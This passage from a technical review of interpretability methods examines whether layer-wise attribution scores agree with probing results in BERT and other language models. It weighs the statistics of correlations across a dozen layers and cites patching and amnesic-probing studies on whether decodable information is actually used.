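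The case is weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed the next token in a quarter of the prompts. Removing the features that both attributions shared cut the score to 2.93 and changed the next token in 67% of prompts, so the two computations overlap considerably. The reasoning result is also hard to interpret because the probe gave every test prompt a negative score. The removal moved the score towards zero, so it weakened a signal for the absence of reasoning.

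The results for Llama were less convincing. The belief layer for truthfulness was layer 1, where the probe's accuracy was 55.2%, barely above chance, and removing its 11 or so probe-only features had almost no effect on the score. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude. The next token still stayed the same in both cases, and it changed in every prompt when they removed the output-only features.

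Number agreement should produce more overlap than toxicity does, because a model can detect a toxic quotation and still continue with a neutral word, but it can't choose between "do" and "does" without using number. For the BERT sentences, it would still be useful to take the number probe's score at the masked position after each layer and attribute it to the words of the sentence, since the attribution and the probe would then share the same position and target. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, the attributions would add up to the change in the probe score from the baseline, so their total would follow the probe score automatically. A researcher would still need to test whether the method divides that total correctly between "pictures" and the other words, and could do so by deleting or replacing words.

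### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state a general rule for comparing attribution methods. They trace the differences between methods to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- which baseline to compare the input with;
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input;
- how to disturb the input;
- which quantity to preserve when passing credit back through the network.

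They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the choices that define what each computes, because disagreement under different choices reflects those choices rather than the model.

They recommend that researchers first confirm that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features. Researchers should then compare the baselines and the definitions of absence, and measure how much error each method's approximations introduce. They should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches. DeepLift and Value Zeroing fail at the first step because DeepLift explains the verb's score, while Value Zeroing explains a change in the masked position's hidden state.

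Sarpong and Commey wrote the rule for attribution methods. A probe isn't one, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons with a probe, even when the two agree. In the invented network, a mixing score of (0, 1, 1, 1) would match the probe's level perfectly but wrongly indicate mixing at two layers. Value Zeroing's correlation of 0.65 could therefore come from accurate scores in a network that mixes more in later layers, or from scores that are too high in those layers.

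If researchers apply the rule too strictly, they could explain away every unwelcome disagreement, because almost any two methods differ in some choice. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist makes this harder, because authors who follow it state their choices before any dispute arises. Its ten items include the exact output being explained, the baseline, the approximation budget and any rescaling of the scores. In the BERT comparison, for example, integrated gradients and DeepLift explain the same output, yet their correlations with probing in the fine-tuned model are −0.77 and −1.00. Mohebbi and colleagues don't state the baseline for either method, so a reader can't tell whether the gap comes from the methods or from different baselines.

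## What a rank correlation over a dozen layers can show

Even if a probe's profile were the right reference for an attribution score, a high Spearman's rho might not mean that the two profiles match. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* computes each rho from two short series, probably of 12 values each. Both series change with depth, which alone can produce a strong correlation.

### The layer number as a baseline

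Mohebbi and colleagues write that the probing score "goes up monotonically" through the layers. If so, the probe's ranks are the layer numbers, from layer 1 with the lowest compression to layer 12 with the highest, and every rho in the comparison is a correlation between cue alignment and depth. A method that ignored the sentence and returned the layer number would get a rho of 1, well above Value Zeroing's 0.65.

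Any other quantity that grows with each layer, such as the computing time used so far, could replace the probe without changing any of the correlations. Rho therefore measures how steadily a method's cue alignment rises, and it can miss a match at particular layers. Suppose a method gave "pictures" its highest score at layer 9, its second highest at layer 4, and the same low score at the other ten layers. Layers 4 and 9 are exactly where Mohebbi and colleagues point to jumps in the probe's results, but the method's rho would be only 0.03, because the two layers are equally far from the middle of the network.

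A common remedy is partial correlation, which removes from both series whatever the layer number predicts and correlates what is left. This is impossible with the ranks here, because the layer number predicts the probe's ranks perfectly and leaves nothing to correlate. It would work with the compression values themselves, because they rise unevenly.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) controls for layer number. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its output. The paper compares their effect at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B with the accuracy of the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state. Both tend to increase with depth. Across five kinds of prompt, the pooled correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after the control. For geography prompts it fell from 0.76 to 0.37 (p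 = 0.067), while for prompts that continue a sequence it rose from 0.81 to 0.87. The control doesn't explain the whole change, because the first figure in each pair is a rank correlation and the second is an ordinary one.

This control also removes only a linear trend. In Billa's data, logit-lens accuracy is zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt and then climbs steeply. Steering works only in late layers. Two unrelated profiles with that shape would still correlate after a linear trend was removed.

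A more thorough control needs several measurements at each layer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested which properties of hidden states predict successful steering, using six models and 38 datasets. They could subtract each layer's average and so compare datasets at the same depth. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the differences between contrasting hidden states occupy, had a correlation with steering success of between 0.16 and 0.39 in the individual models, but only 0.07 across all models after the control for layers. A signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the distance between two groups of hidden states with the spread inside them, still had a correlation of 0.74 after the same control. The BERT comparison has only one value per layer for each method, so subtracting each layer's average would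 leave nothing to correlate.

### Significance with 12 layers

Anyone can work out rough p-values from the published correlations. The usual formula is

*t* = *ρ* √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *ρ*²))

If the 12 layers are treated as independent observations, the rank correlation of 0.65 for Value Zeroing in the pre-trained BERT gives *t* = 0.65 × √(10 / 0.5775) ≈ 2.70 and a two-sided p of about 0.02. With five observations, the same correlation gives *t* ≈ 1.48 and a p of about 0.24. Fisher's transformation gives approximate 95% intervals. According to *Assessing time series correlation significance*, arctanh(*ρ*) has a standard deviation of about 1/√(*n* − 3) when the observations are independent.

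| Method and correlation | 12 independent layers: p, interval | 5 effective observations: p, interval |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing, 0.65 | 0.02, from 0.12 to 0.89 | 0.24, from −0.54 to 0.97 |
| Norm-based (2020), 0.52 | 0.08, from −0.08 to 0.84 | 0.37, from −0.67 to 0.96 |

Ranking Value Zeroing above the norm-based score requires evidence that the gap of 0.13 between their correlations isn't chance. Their p-values of 0.02 and 0.08 don't provide it, even though they fall on either side of 0.05. Both correlations use the same probe profile, so the significance of the gap depends on how similar the two methods' own profiles are, which Mohebbi and colleagues don't report. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a series, gives a p of about 0.61 if the methods' profiles correlate at 0.5, and about 0.27 if they correlate at 0.9. The gap would be significant only if they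 correlated at more than about 0.96, even with all 12 layers counted as independent.

A single layer can produce a gap of this size. If a score rises through the first 11 layers and then drops at layer 12 to its third-lowest value, its rho with depth is 0.69. If it drops to its lowest value instead, rho is 0.54.

Mohebbi and colleagues use rho as evidence that a method is reliable, so we need to know how often an unreliable method would do as well. That makes p-values relevant, even though BERT has exactly 12 layers and nobody is drawing a sample. They wouldn't apply if rho were only meant to describe this network.

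### Why neighbouring layers don't count separately

If every unreliable method produced a straight line across the layers, with an equal chance of rising or falling, half of them would have a rho of exactly 1 with a rising probe, however many layers the network had. Real profiles are less smooth, but a probe's result at layer 9 is usually close to its result at layer 8, because the residual connections carry most of the hidden state forward. Statisticians call this similarity between neighbouring values autocorrelation.

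The problem is well known for measurements over time. According to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, slow drift in recordings can produce apparently significant "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain that shuffling one series doesn't solve this because it destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled series correlate too weakly and the real correlation looks more unusual than it is. Billa ran such a test, in which none of 10,000 shuffles matched the observed correlation, and acknowledges that it ignores autocorrelation. He relies on the partial correlation to handle autocorrelation, but removing a trend doesn't make the remaining values independent.

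An effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives one of the earliest formulas, in which *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of each series with itself shifted by one step:

*N* = *n* (1 − *r*₁*r*₂) / (1 + *r*₁*r*₂)

A profile that rises in a straight line over 12 layers has an *r*₁ of 0.75 by the usual estimate. If the attribution profile has an *r*₂ of 0.55, then *N* = 12 × (1 − 0.4125) / (1 + 0.4125) ≈ 5. The formula assumes series without a trend, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that it is reasonable to treat BERT's 12 layers as about five independent observations.

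Yuan and Shou's test shifts one series against the other and checks whether the unshifted position gives the strongest correlation. It can't be used on BERT's dozen layers, because reaching a significance level of 0.05 requires discarding at least 19 values from each end of a series. The test also requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout, and a profile that starts at chance and climbs is not stationary.

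### The moving-block bootstrap

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, used a different correction for autocorrelation across layers. They asked which layers are responsible when typos, scanning errors or similar disturbances make a language model fail at a maths problem, and measured responsibility in three ways:

- **Sensitivity** is the cosine distance between the average hidden states for the clean and the disturbed problem.
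- **Causality** is the share of failed problems that the model solves after activation patching, which here puts the clean hidden state back at one layer.
- **Repair** is the change in accuracy after training a small adapter, a set of added weights, in a window of five layers.

The sensitivity measure shows how far a hidden state moves, but not what one can read from it. It uses no labels or classifier, so it is not a probe. The study therefore doesn't repeat the BERT comparison on newer models, but its correlations across layers have the same statistical problem.

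Labiosa and colleagues found that autocorrelation faded only after five to eight layers, so they resampled blocks of five. For a model with 32 layers, the standard procedure is:

1. List each layer's sensitivity and patching recovery as a pair, in the order of the layers.
2. Form every run of five neighbouring layers (1 to 5, 2 to 6, and so on), which gives 28 overlapping blocks.
3. Draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, and join them until they cover 32 layers. Seven blocks are enough, with the last one cut short.
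4. Calculate Spearman's rho for the new series.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

A block bootstrap resamples neighbouring layers together, so the resampled series keep most of the original autocorrelation. An ordinary bootstrap draws single layers and treats them as independent, which usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

Labiosa and colleagues treat patching as reliable only if replacing the hidden states at all layers restores at least 80% of the failed answers. Two of the five models in their main comparison met this condition. The correlation between sensitivity and patching recovery was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 (interval −0.99 to −0.79) and −0.72 in Llama-3 (interval −0.98 to −0.45). They report p below 0.001 for both and put the effective sample size at three to five.

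These figures are hard to reconcile. Five independent observations can be ranked in 120 orders, so even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p of 2/120, or about 0.017. A p below 0.001 requires at least seven observations. With five effective observations, the *t* formula gives a p of about 0.05 for a correlation of −0.88 and 0.17 for −0.72.

The likely explanation is that the bootstrap p measures only how stable the negative sign is within this network. Each resampled layer keeps its own pair of values, so if sensitivity generally rises with depth while patching recovery falls, nearly every resample has a negative correlation and p is low. The bootstrap doesn't estimate how often two unrelated profiles with opposite trends would correlate this strongly. Labiosa and colleagues repeated the analysis with blocks of two to eight layers and the result stayed significant, but changing the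 block size doesn't remove a trend either.

Llama-3 fits the explanation of opposite trends well, since its sensitivity increases towards the output and patching works best in the first eight layers. Phi-3.5 is harder to explain because its sensitivity has a flat or falling linear trend and patching also works best early, which would suggest a positive correlation. A few very large sensitivity values in the first layers could pull the linear trend down even if most of the ranks rise with depth.

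Labiosa and colleagues admit that the small effective sample is a weakness, and they make a fairly modest claim. They argue that sensitivity and causality can't be noisy measurements of the same underlying map, because the correlation would then be positive. The adapter experiments give separate evidence that causality and repair differ. Restoring clean hidden states helped most in early layers, but adapters placed there lowered accuracy on disturbed problems, and adapters in the deepest windows did the least harm. This result doesn't depend on treating layers as observations, because each window in the sweep had three training runs for nearly all the models.

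The study also shows that correlations of the size seen in BERT can fail to predict results in a new model. In the first three models, adapter success had correlations of 0.54 to 0.75 (ignoring sign) with two properties of the untouched models, the effective rank of the attention weights and the size of the gradients. Labiosa and colleagues then used these properties to predict the best window in Qwen2.5-7B before running the experiment. They predicted layers 8 to 11, but adapters there lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, the worst result of any single window in that model. Small samples may not be the only cause of the failure, because the original correlations relied on an evaluation that cut off long answers.

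Block resampling would be of little use for BERT itself, because twelve layers contain only eight overlapping blocks of five. Each resample would need three of these blocks, so the method could produce at most 512 different series.

### What ranks and averages hide

Rank correlations are also harder to interpret when many layers have the same score. For arithmetic prompts, Billa found a logit-lens accuracy of exactly zero at 20 of the 26 layers. These 20 layers share one rank, so rho can be at most √(1 − (20³ − 20) / (26³ − 26)) ≈ 0.74, assuming that the steering effects have no ties. The reported value of 0.72 is therefore close to the highest possible, whereas without ties the maximum would be 1.

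Another problem is that averaging cue alignment over the test sentences can produce a profile that no sentence has. Suppose half the sentences have a cue alignment of 0.6 at layer 4 and 0.2 at layer 9, and the other half have the reverse. The average is 0.4 at both layers. Pooling the three kinds of agreement can blend profiles in the same way.

### A stronger version of the test

A hypothetical six-layer network shows how a few changes would improve the test. The table gives the probe's level and gain in bits saved. Method A's scores follow the gains closely, while method B's rise gradually with depth.

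| | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | *ρ* with level | *ρ* with gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's level | 3 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 21 | 25 | – | – |
| Probe's gain | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Method A | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.94 | −0.31 |
| Layer number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.00 | −0.09 |

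Method B tracks the level of the probing results far better than method A, but the layer number in the last row tracks it even better than B. B's high correlation may therefore reflect only that its scores rise with depth. Comparing the scores with the gains in the probing results from one layer to the next removes most of this advantage. For a cumulative score such as rollout, a researcher would correlate the layer-to-layer changes in both profiles. Reporting an ordinary correlation alongside rho is useful because it also takes the size of the jumps into account.

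Six or 12 layers are still very few, and the best way to get more evidence is to repeat the comparison across tasks. With separate profiles for the five agreement datasets, one could check whether each probe profile matches the attribution profile for its own dataset better than those for the other four. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* applies this logic to brain recordings, comparing neural activity with behaviour from the same session and from other sessions. A trend common to all the datasets would raise the correlations for wrong pairings as much as for the right ones. There are 120 ways to pair five probe profiles with five attribution profiles, so if the correct pairing had the highest total correlation, p would be 1/120, or about 0.008.

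Yuan and Shou consider such comparisons valid for independent and identical trials. The agreement datasets are neither independent nor identical, so the p-value would be approximate. The test would also fail to detect a good method if BERT moved grammatical number at the same layers in every construction. Correlating the profiles sentence by sentence would help show whether it does, but this requires a measure of the probe's performance on individual sentences, such as the bits needed to send each label.

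Resampling the sentences gives an interval for the measurement error in one network, but testing whether the result would hold in another requires several models, or several copies of one model trained from different random starting weights. The probes should also be trained with several random seeds. The researcher would calculate the difference between the two methods' correlations for each copy, then report an interval for the average difference. If method A beat method B in all eight independently trained copies, a two-sided sign test would give a p of 2/256, or about 0.008. If it did so in only six, p would be about 0.29.

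## Whether encoded information is also used

Better statistics would not make the comparison with probing valid if BERT did not use the information that the probe detects. BERT must use grammatical number somewhere to do so well on the agreement sentences, but it may not do so at the layers and positions where a probe can detect it. Several studies have examined this by training probes on a network and then changing its hidden states to see whether the output changes.

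### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense gave no clue to the answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

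In a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states, the tense probe reached 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Guessing gives 50%. Similarly, a probe for the subject's grammatical number scored 78.8% on a network trained only on singular subjects and 79.5% on one trained on both singular and plural subjects.

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized the BiLSTM with random word vectors, probing accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number. A probe can therefore succeed because the pretrained vectors already encoded the information, even if the network's current task doesn't require it.

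BERT's case is different because predicting hidden words often does require number. A more direct test is to delete a property from BERT's own hidden states and see whether its predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for six grammatical properties:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. Its weights form a matrix *W*.
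2. Multiply every hidden state *h* by a projection *P* chosen so that *W P h* = 0. The classifier can no longer read anything from the result.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and repeat, until the best classifier does no more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the cleaned states to BERT's word-prediction step and compare its accuracy with the original.

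Any damage to a hidden state could hurt the predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for the last layer, where BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. A dependency label names a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Always guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
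|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable but unused information. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, yet deleting them slightly improved the predictions. For parts of speech, deleting the information hurt the predictions much more than removing random directions did, so BERT seems to use it. The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret because the procedure left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

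Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict a property's importance. They print the Spearman correlation as 8.5, which is impossible, but the values in their table give a rho of −0.09 between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction, which fits their p-value of 0.871. This result depends heavily on using raw accuracy. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but it is only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. If we rank the properties by their improvement over this baseline, rho rises to 0.77, with a p-value of about 0.07. Six properties are too few to settle whether probe accuracy predicts importance in general, so the individual cases are more informative than either correlation.

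The figures in the table also come from unmasked words. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, as in the agreement test, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting the information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a masked word from context.

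### A network that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) later compared probing and patching layer by layer in a vision transformer of BERT's size, with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It computes its final answer from one extra token, CLS, which has the same role as the masked position in BERT.

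Huang and Chang trained the network to count black shapes on a plain background. They generated 100 images for each count from 1 to 10, and the network reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images. For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the total count from the CLS token, a background token, or a token covering an object.

For patching, they paired each image with a copy that lacked some of its objects. In the main example, the original has a small square (A) and a rectangle (B), and the copy has only A. They copied hidden states between the two images at each layer in turn and measured the gap between the network's scores for "2" and "1".

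Copying the hidden state of B into the image without B changed the count from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patches into the image with B changed it from 2 to 1. Both changes occurred only in early layers, as one would expect if those layers process each object locally.

Swapping A is more informative because A is present in both images. In the middle layers, moving A's hidden state from the two-object image into the one-object image raised the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap lowered it from 2 to 1. A's hidden state must therefore already contain information about the rest of the image, but the probes could decode the total count from object tokens only weakly at this depth.

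| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count decodable from object tokens | poorly | weakly, but increasingly | over 90% |
| Swapping object tokens changes the answer | yes, by adding or removing an object | yes, even for an object in both images | no |
| Count decodable from CLS | poorly | over 90% | over 90% |
| Swapping CLS changes the answer | no | no | yes |

Huang and Chang patched 20 image pairs with different counts and report the same general pattern in all of them. In larger scenes, the middle-layer swaps moved the answer in the right direction but did not always reach the full count. For example, they took an image of a lone rectangle and replaced the rectangle's hidden state with the one from an image with four objects. The answer rose to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (numbered from zero) and went back to 1 at layers 9 to 11.

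As in BERT, the mismatch in the final layers partly follows from the design, because no attention step remains to move information to the position that gives the answer. The mismatch in the middle layers is less predictable, but the probe had a harder task there than the swap did. The probe had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, while the swap only had to move the answer between two. A hidden state that encodes the count only roughly could be enough for the swap to change the answer but not for the probe to identify the count. A probe trained to separate "1" from "2" would have made the comparison fairer.

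The CLS result matters most for the BERT comparison. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from CLS with over 90% accuracy, but replacing CLS there did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding new signals from the object tokens to CLS. They call this explanation preliminary, and they studied only one trained network.

BERT shows signs of the same pattern. At layer 4, the probe of Mohebbi and colleagues cut the message length by about 42%, so the masked position already held decodable information about number. Yet at layer 6, Hao and Linzen could still force the wrong verb by editing the subject's position alone, so the information at the masked position did not yet determine the choice. The two studies used different sentences and different versions of BERT, so the comparison only suggests that number is decodable at the masked position some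 layers before the information there determines the verb.

### Same probe profile, different layers of use

If the layers where a property is decodable were also the layers where it matters, two networks with identical probe profiles should depend on the same layers. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, report a counterexample. Their networks judge whether two academic passages have the same authors. All of them started from ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and had the same training data and training objective. They differ in how they compare the passages:

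- Mean pooling averages the final token vectors of each passage and compares the two averages.
- Token-level comparison matches every token in one passage with the most similar token in the other and adds up the similarities.
- A third version does the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens.

The choice between mean pooling and token-level comparison had a large effect on performance but hardly changed the probe results. In a search for passages by the same authors, recall in the top 20 results was 0.121 with mean pooling and 0.485 with token-level comparison. Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer to predict features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words. For average word length, the best probe explained 57.5% of the variance under mean pooling, 58.0% under token-level comparison, and 57.6% in E5, an existing encoder not trained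 to recognise authors.

For patching, they used sets of three passages: a reference passage, another by the same authors and a third by different authors. They ran the network on the passage by different authors, replaced its hidden states at one layer with those of the same-author passage, and checked whether the network then ranked the passages correctly. Recovery is the share of cases ranked correctly, and chance is 0.5. Recovery first exceeded 0.75 at layer 10 under mean pooling, layer 16 under token-level comparison and layer 15 for pairs of tokens.

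These results support a weaker conclusion than they seem to, because the probes detect style features rather than authorship. The networks may still differ in how early a probe could identify the author. The proper comparison would use a probe for the property that the scores depend on, and it might well show different profiles.

The patching results have a more basic problem. If every hidden state at a layer comes from the same-author passage, the later layers receive no other input and should reproduce that passage's normal score. Recovery should therefore be complete at every layer, but under token-level comparison it dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4 at layers 3 to 12, which is worse than chance. The procedure must have differed from its description, perhaps in how it handled passages of unequal length. Until someone explains the low values, the exact layer numbers of 10, 15 and 16 are doubtful.

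### Expertise inferred from a conversation

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied the same question in a much larger network, Llama-3.3-70B, using a property that is never stated in its input. They had the model write 28 conversations about planning a research project, each between two characters. Each character had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and could not mention their credentials, so each had to infer the other's level from the other's writing.

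A linear probe was used to predict the partner's level from the hidden state just before the model writes its next message, at every fourth of the 80 layers. Its accuracy was highest at layer 8, at 0.79, and was near chance by layer 40. Guessing gives 0.25, and a classifier given only surface features such as sentence length and hedging words reached 0.32.

For patching they used 48 pairs of conversations that differed in one character's level. They added the difference between the two hidden states at one layer and let the later layers run. Then they measured how far the probe's confidence at the last layer had moved towards the other conversation:

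*E* = (*p*(patched) − *p*(target)) / (*p*(source) − *p*(target))

Here the target is the conversation that receives the patch, and the source is the one that supplies it. *E* was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 on. Random vectors of the same length had no comparable effect. Patching also changed the network's output. A patch at layer 32 replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while patches in the first layers replaced 3%.

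The contrast between layers 8 and 36 is large, but it doesn't establish when the model uses information about the partner's expertise. *E* measures the confidence of another probe, not the content of the reply, and that probe reads a layer where the partner's level is barely decodable. *E* also has to approach 1 in late layers, because fewer layers remain to undo the change. The two conversations also differ in wording, so the patch transfers those differences along with the partner's level, and either may have changed the tokens.

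The value at layer 8 could also be near zero because later layers can still read the partner's original messages at all the earlier positions, if the patch changes only the last one. The model may use the early information about expertise at those positions, or gather it again. Okamoto and Sarti present the study as an initial demonstration on a single model, and its most secure finding is that decodability peaks early.

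### Directions that a probe reads

Interventions can also target the directions that a probe relies on. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using a task whose correct solution is known. They trained small transformers, with two layers of one attention head each, to predict the next bracket in balanced sequences such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Their main models were at least 98.2% accurate on matching brackets ten or more positions apart.

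Probes could recover how many brackets were open (the depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure (the distance). In the main model, predicted and true depths correlated at 0.67. Deleting the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in four harder versions of the task. Deleting two directions for distance also had no measurable effect in the main model, while deleting two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Stopping the closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket in the second layer lowered accuracy by about 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

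A further experiment complicates this result. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, attention to the correct bracket, normally about 0.98, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The network evidently uses something in those directions to decide where to attend. The probes had read the hidden states after the final layer, where deleting a direction could not affect attention because it had already been computed.

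They also trained the same kind of network on subject–verb agreement, with up to three attractors between the subject and the verb. A probe decoded the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. In three of four training runs, blocking the connection from subject to verb in the second layer reduced agreement accuracy to chance, which shows that a network this small can depend on a single connection to use the subject's number. They found no case in which number was decodable but unused.

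Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a probe into smaller parts. The probe separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a language model that they had instructed to answer deceptively. At layer 20 they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of features of which only a few are active at a time. With *fᵢ* for the strength of feature *i*, *dᵢ* for its direction and *w* for the probe's direction,

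*h* ≈ Σᵢ *fᵢ dᵢ*, and therefore *w · h* ≈ Σᵢ *fᵢ* (*w · dᵢ*)

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of *w · dᵢ*, which is how closely each aligns with the probe. A second ranking used gradients, measuring how sensitive the gap between the scores for "True" and "False" is to each feature. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10, and their top 100 features had 12 in common. Tiwari and colleagues then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed:

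| What they deleted | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Features chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the shared features did, but changed only half as many answers. Part of what a probe detects can therefore have little effect on the output.

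Even so, deleting the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, and deleting the features chosen by alignment and strength together changed nearly as many. The most aligned features had a weak effect because ranking by alignment alone ignores how strongly each feature is active. The study's title is therefore broader than its evidence, which covers one way of interpreting a probe's weights in one layer of one model.

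### Objections to interventions

All of these studies treat a change in the output as evidence that the network uses the encoded information, and an unchanged output as evidence that it doesn't, but either inference can be wrong.

An intervention may create a hidden state that the network would never produce on its own. The output can then change because the later layers receive input unlike what they normally receive, even if the normal computation didn't use the deleted information. Replacing a hidden state with a real one from another input usually disrupts the network less than deleting directions, but the new state may still conflict with the hidden states around it. For example, if a researcher puts a hidden state from a singular sentence into the masked position of a plural one, BERT receives singular evidence at the mask and plural evidence at "pictures", a combination that may never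 occur in ordinary text.

Controls can rule out some of these effects. Deleting random directions shows how much damage comes from losing any information, but this control may be too weak if the random directions carry less of the hidden state than the chosen one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this when testing Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. When they deleted a direction that separates the model's representations of text from those of images, performance fell by 15.2 percentage points more on spatial puzzles than on logic puzzles. When they deleted other directions that carried as much of the hidden state, the difference was −1.9 points.

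Tiwari and colleagues checked that Gemma still answered either "True" or "False" in every case. Deleting the shared features changed the answers more than deleting the features most aligned with the probe, even though it removed less of the hidden state's length (5.7% compared with 13.9%). The larger effect therefore didn't come from a larger disturbance. These checks make a general breakdown of the model unlikely, although a network can give a well-formed answer for an abnormal reason.

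Interventions can also miss information that the network uses. A patch along one direction does not affect information spread over other directions, or information that later layers read nonlinearly. Cacioli (2026) notes this limitation of his own results in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, which studies how language models represent the size of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, the distances between hidden states followed numerical size most closely in late layers. But moving hidden states along a direction for size affected comparisons most clearly in an early layer, where the effect was 4.07 times that of random directions, compared with 1.22 times in the late layer.

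That looks like another case of information that is readable but unused, although the late layers may use a different direction from the one Cacioli found. Cacioli fitted 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, and the fit was perfect at every layer, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The contrast was also much weaker in Mistral-7B, at 2.85 times in the early layer and 2.29 times in the late one.

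Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of direction can decide the result. In Chameleon-30B, deleting the direction calculated by their standard method did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Deleting a direction calculated from complete sequences of text and images did, with a gap of 33.2 points between the spatial and logic tasks. The first test alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use this information. Deleting many directions, as amnesic probing does, reduces the risk of this error, but it removes only what a linear classifier can find.

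Backup routes cause a similar error. If attention brings number to the masked position at layer 4 and again at layer 9, deleting it after layer 4 may change nothing, because layer 9 supplies it again. The middle layers of the counting network may work like this, with CLS receiving the count repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues found a clear example in the fourth training run of their agreement network. Blocking the connection from subject to verb in the second layer did not make accuracy collapse, because some of the information arrived through the first layer. Accuracy collapsed when they blocked the connection in both layers.

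The remedy is to intervene on several copies at once. Zhang and colleagues found two groups of layers in another model, Emu3, where deletions harmed nearly the same tasks to similar degrees, with a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. They take this as a sign of redundant copies. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers and positions, so no experiment can rule out every backup. A change in the output under good controls is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the information than an unchanged output is that it doesn't.

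### What a mismatch says about an attribution method

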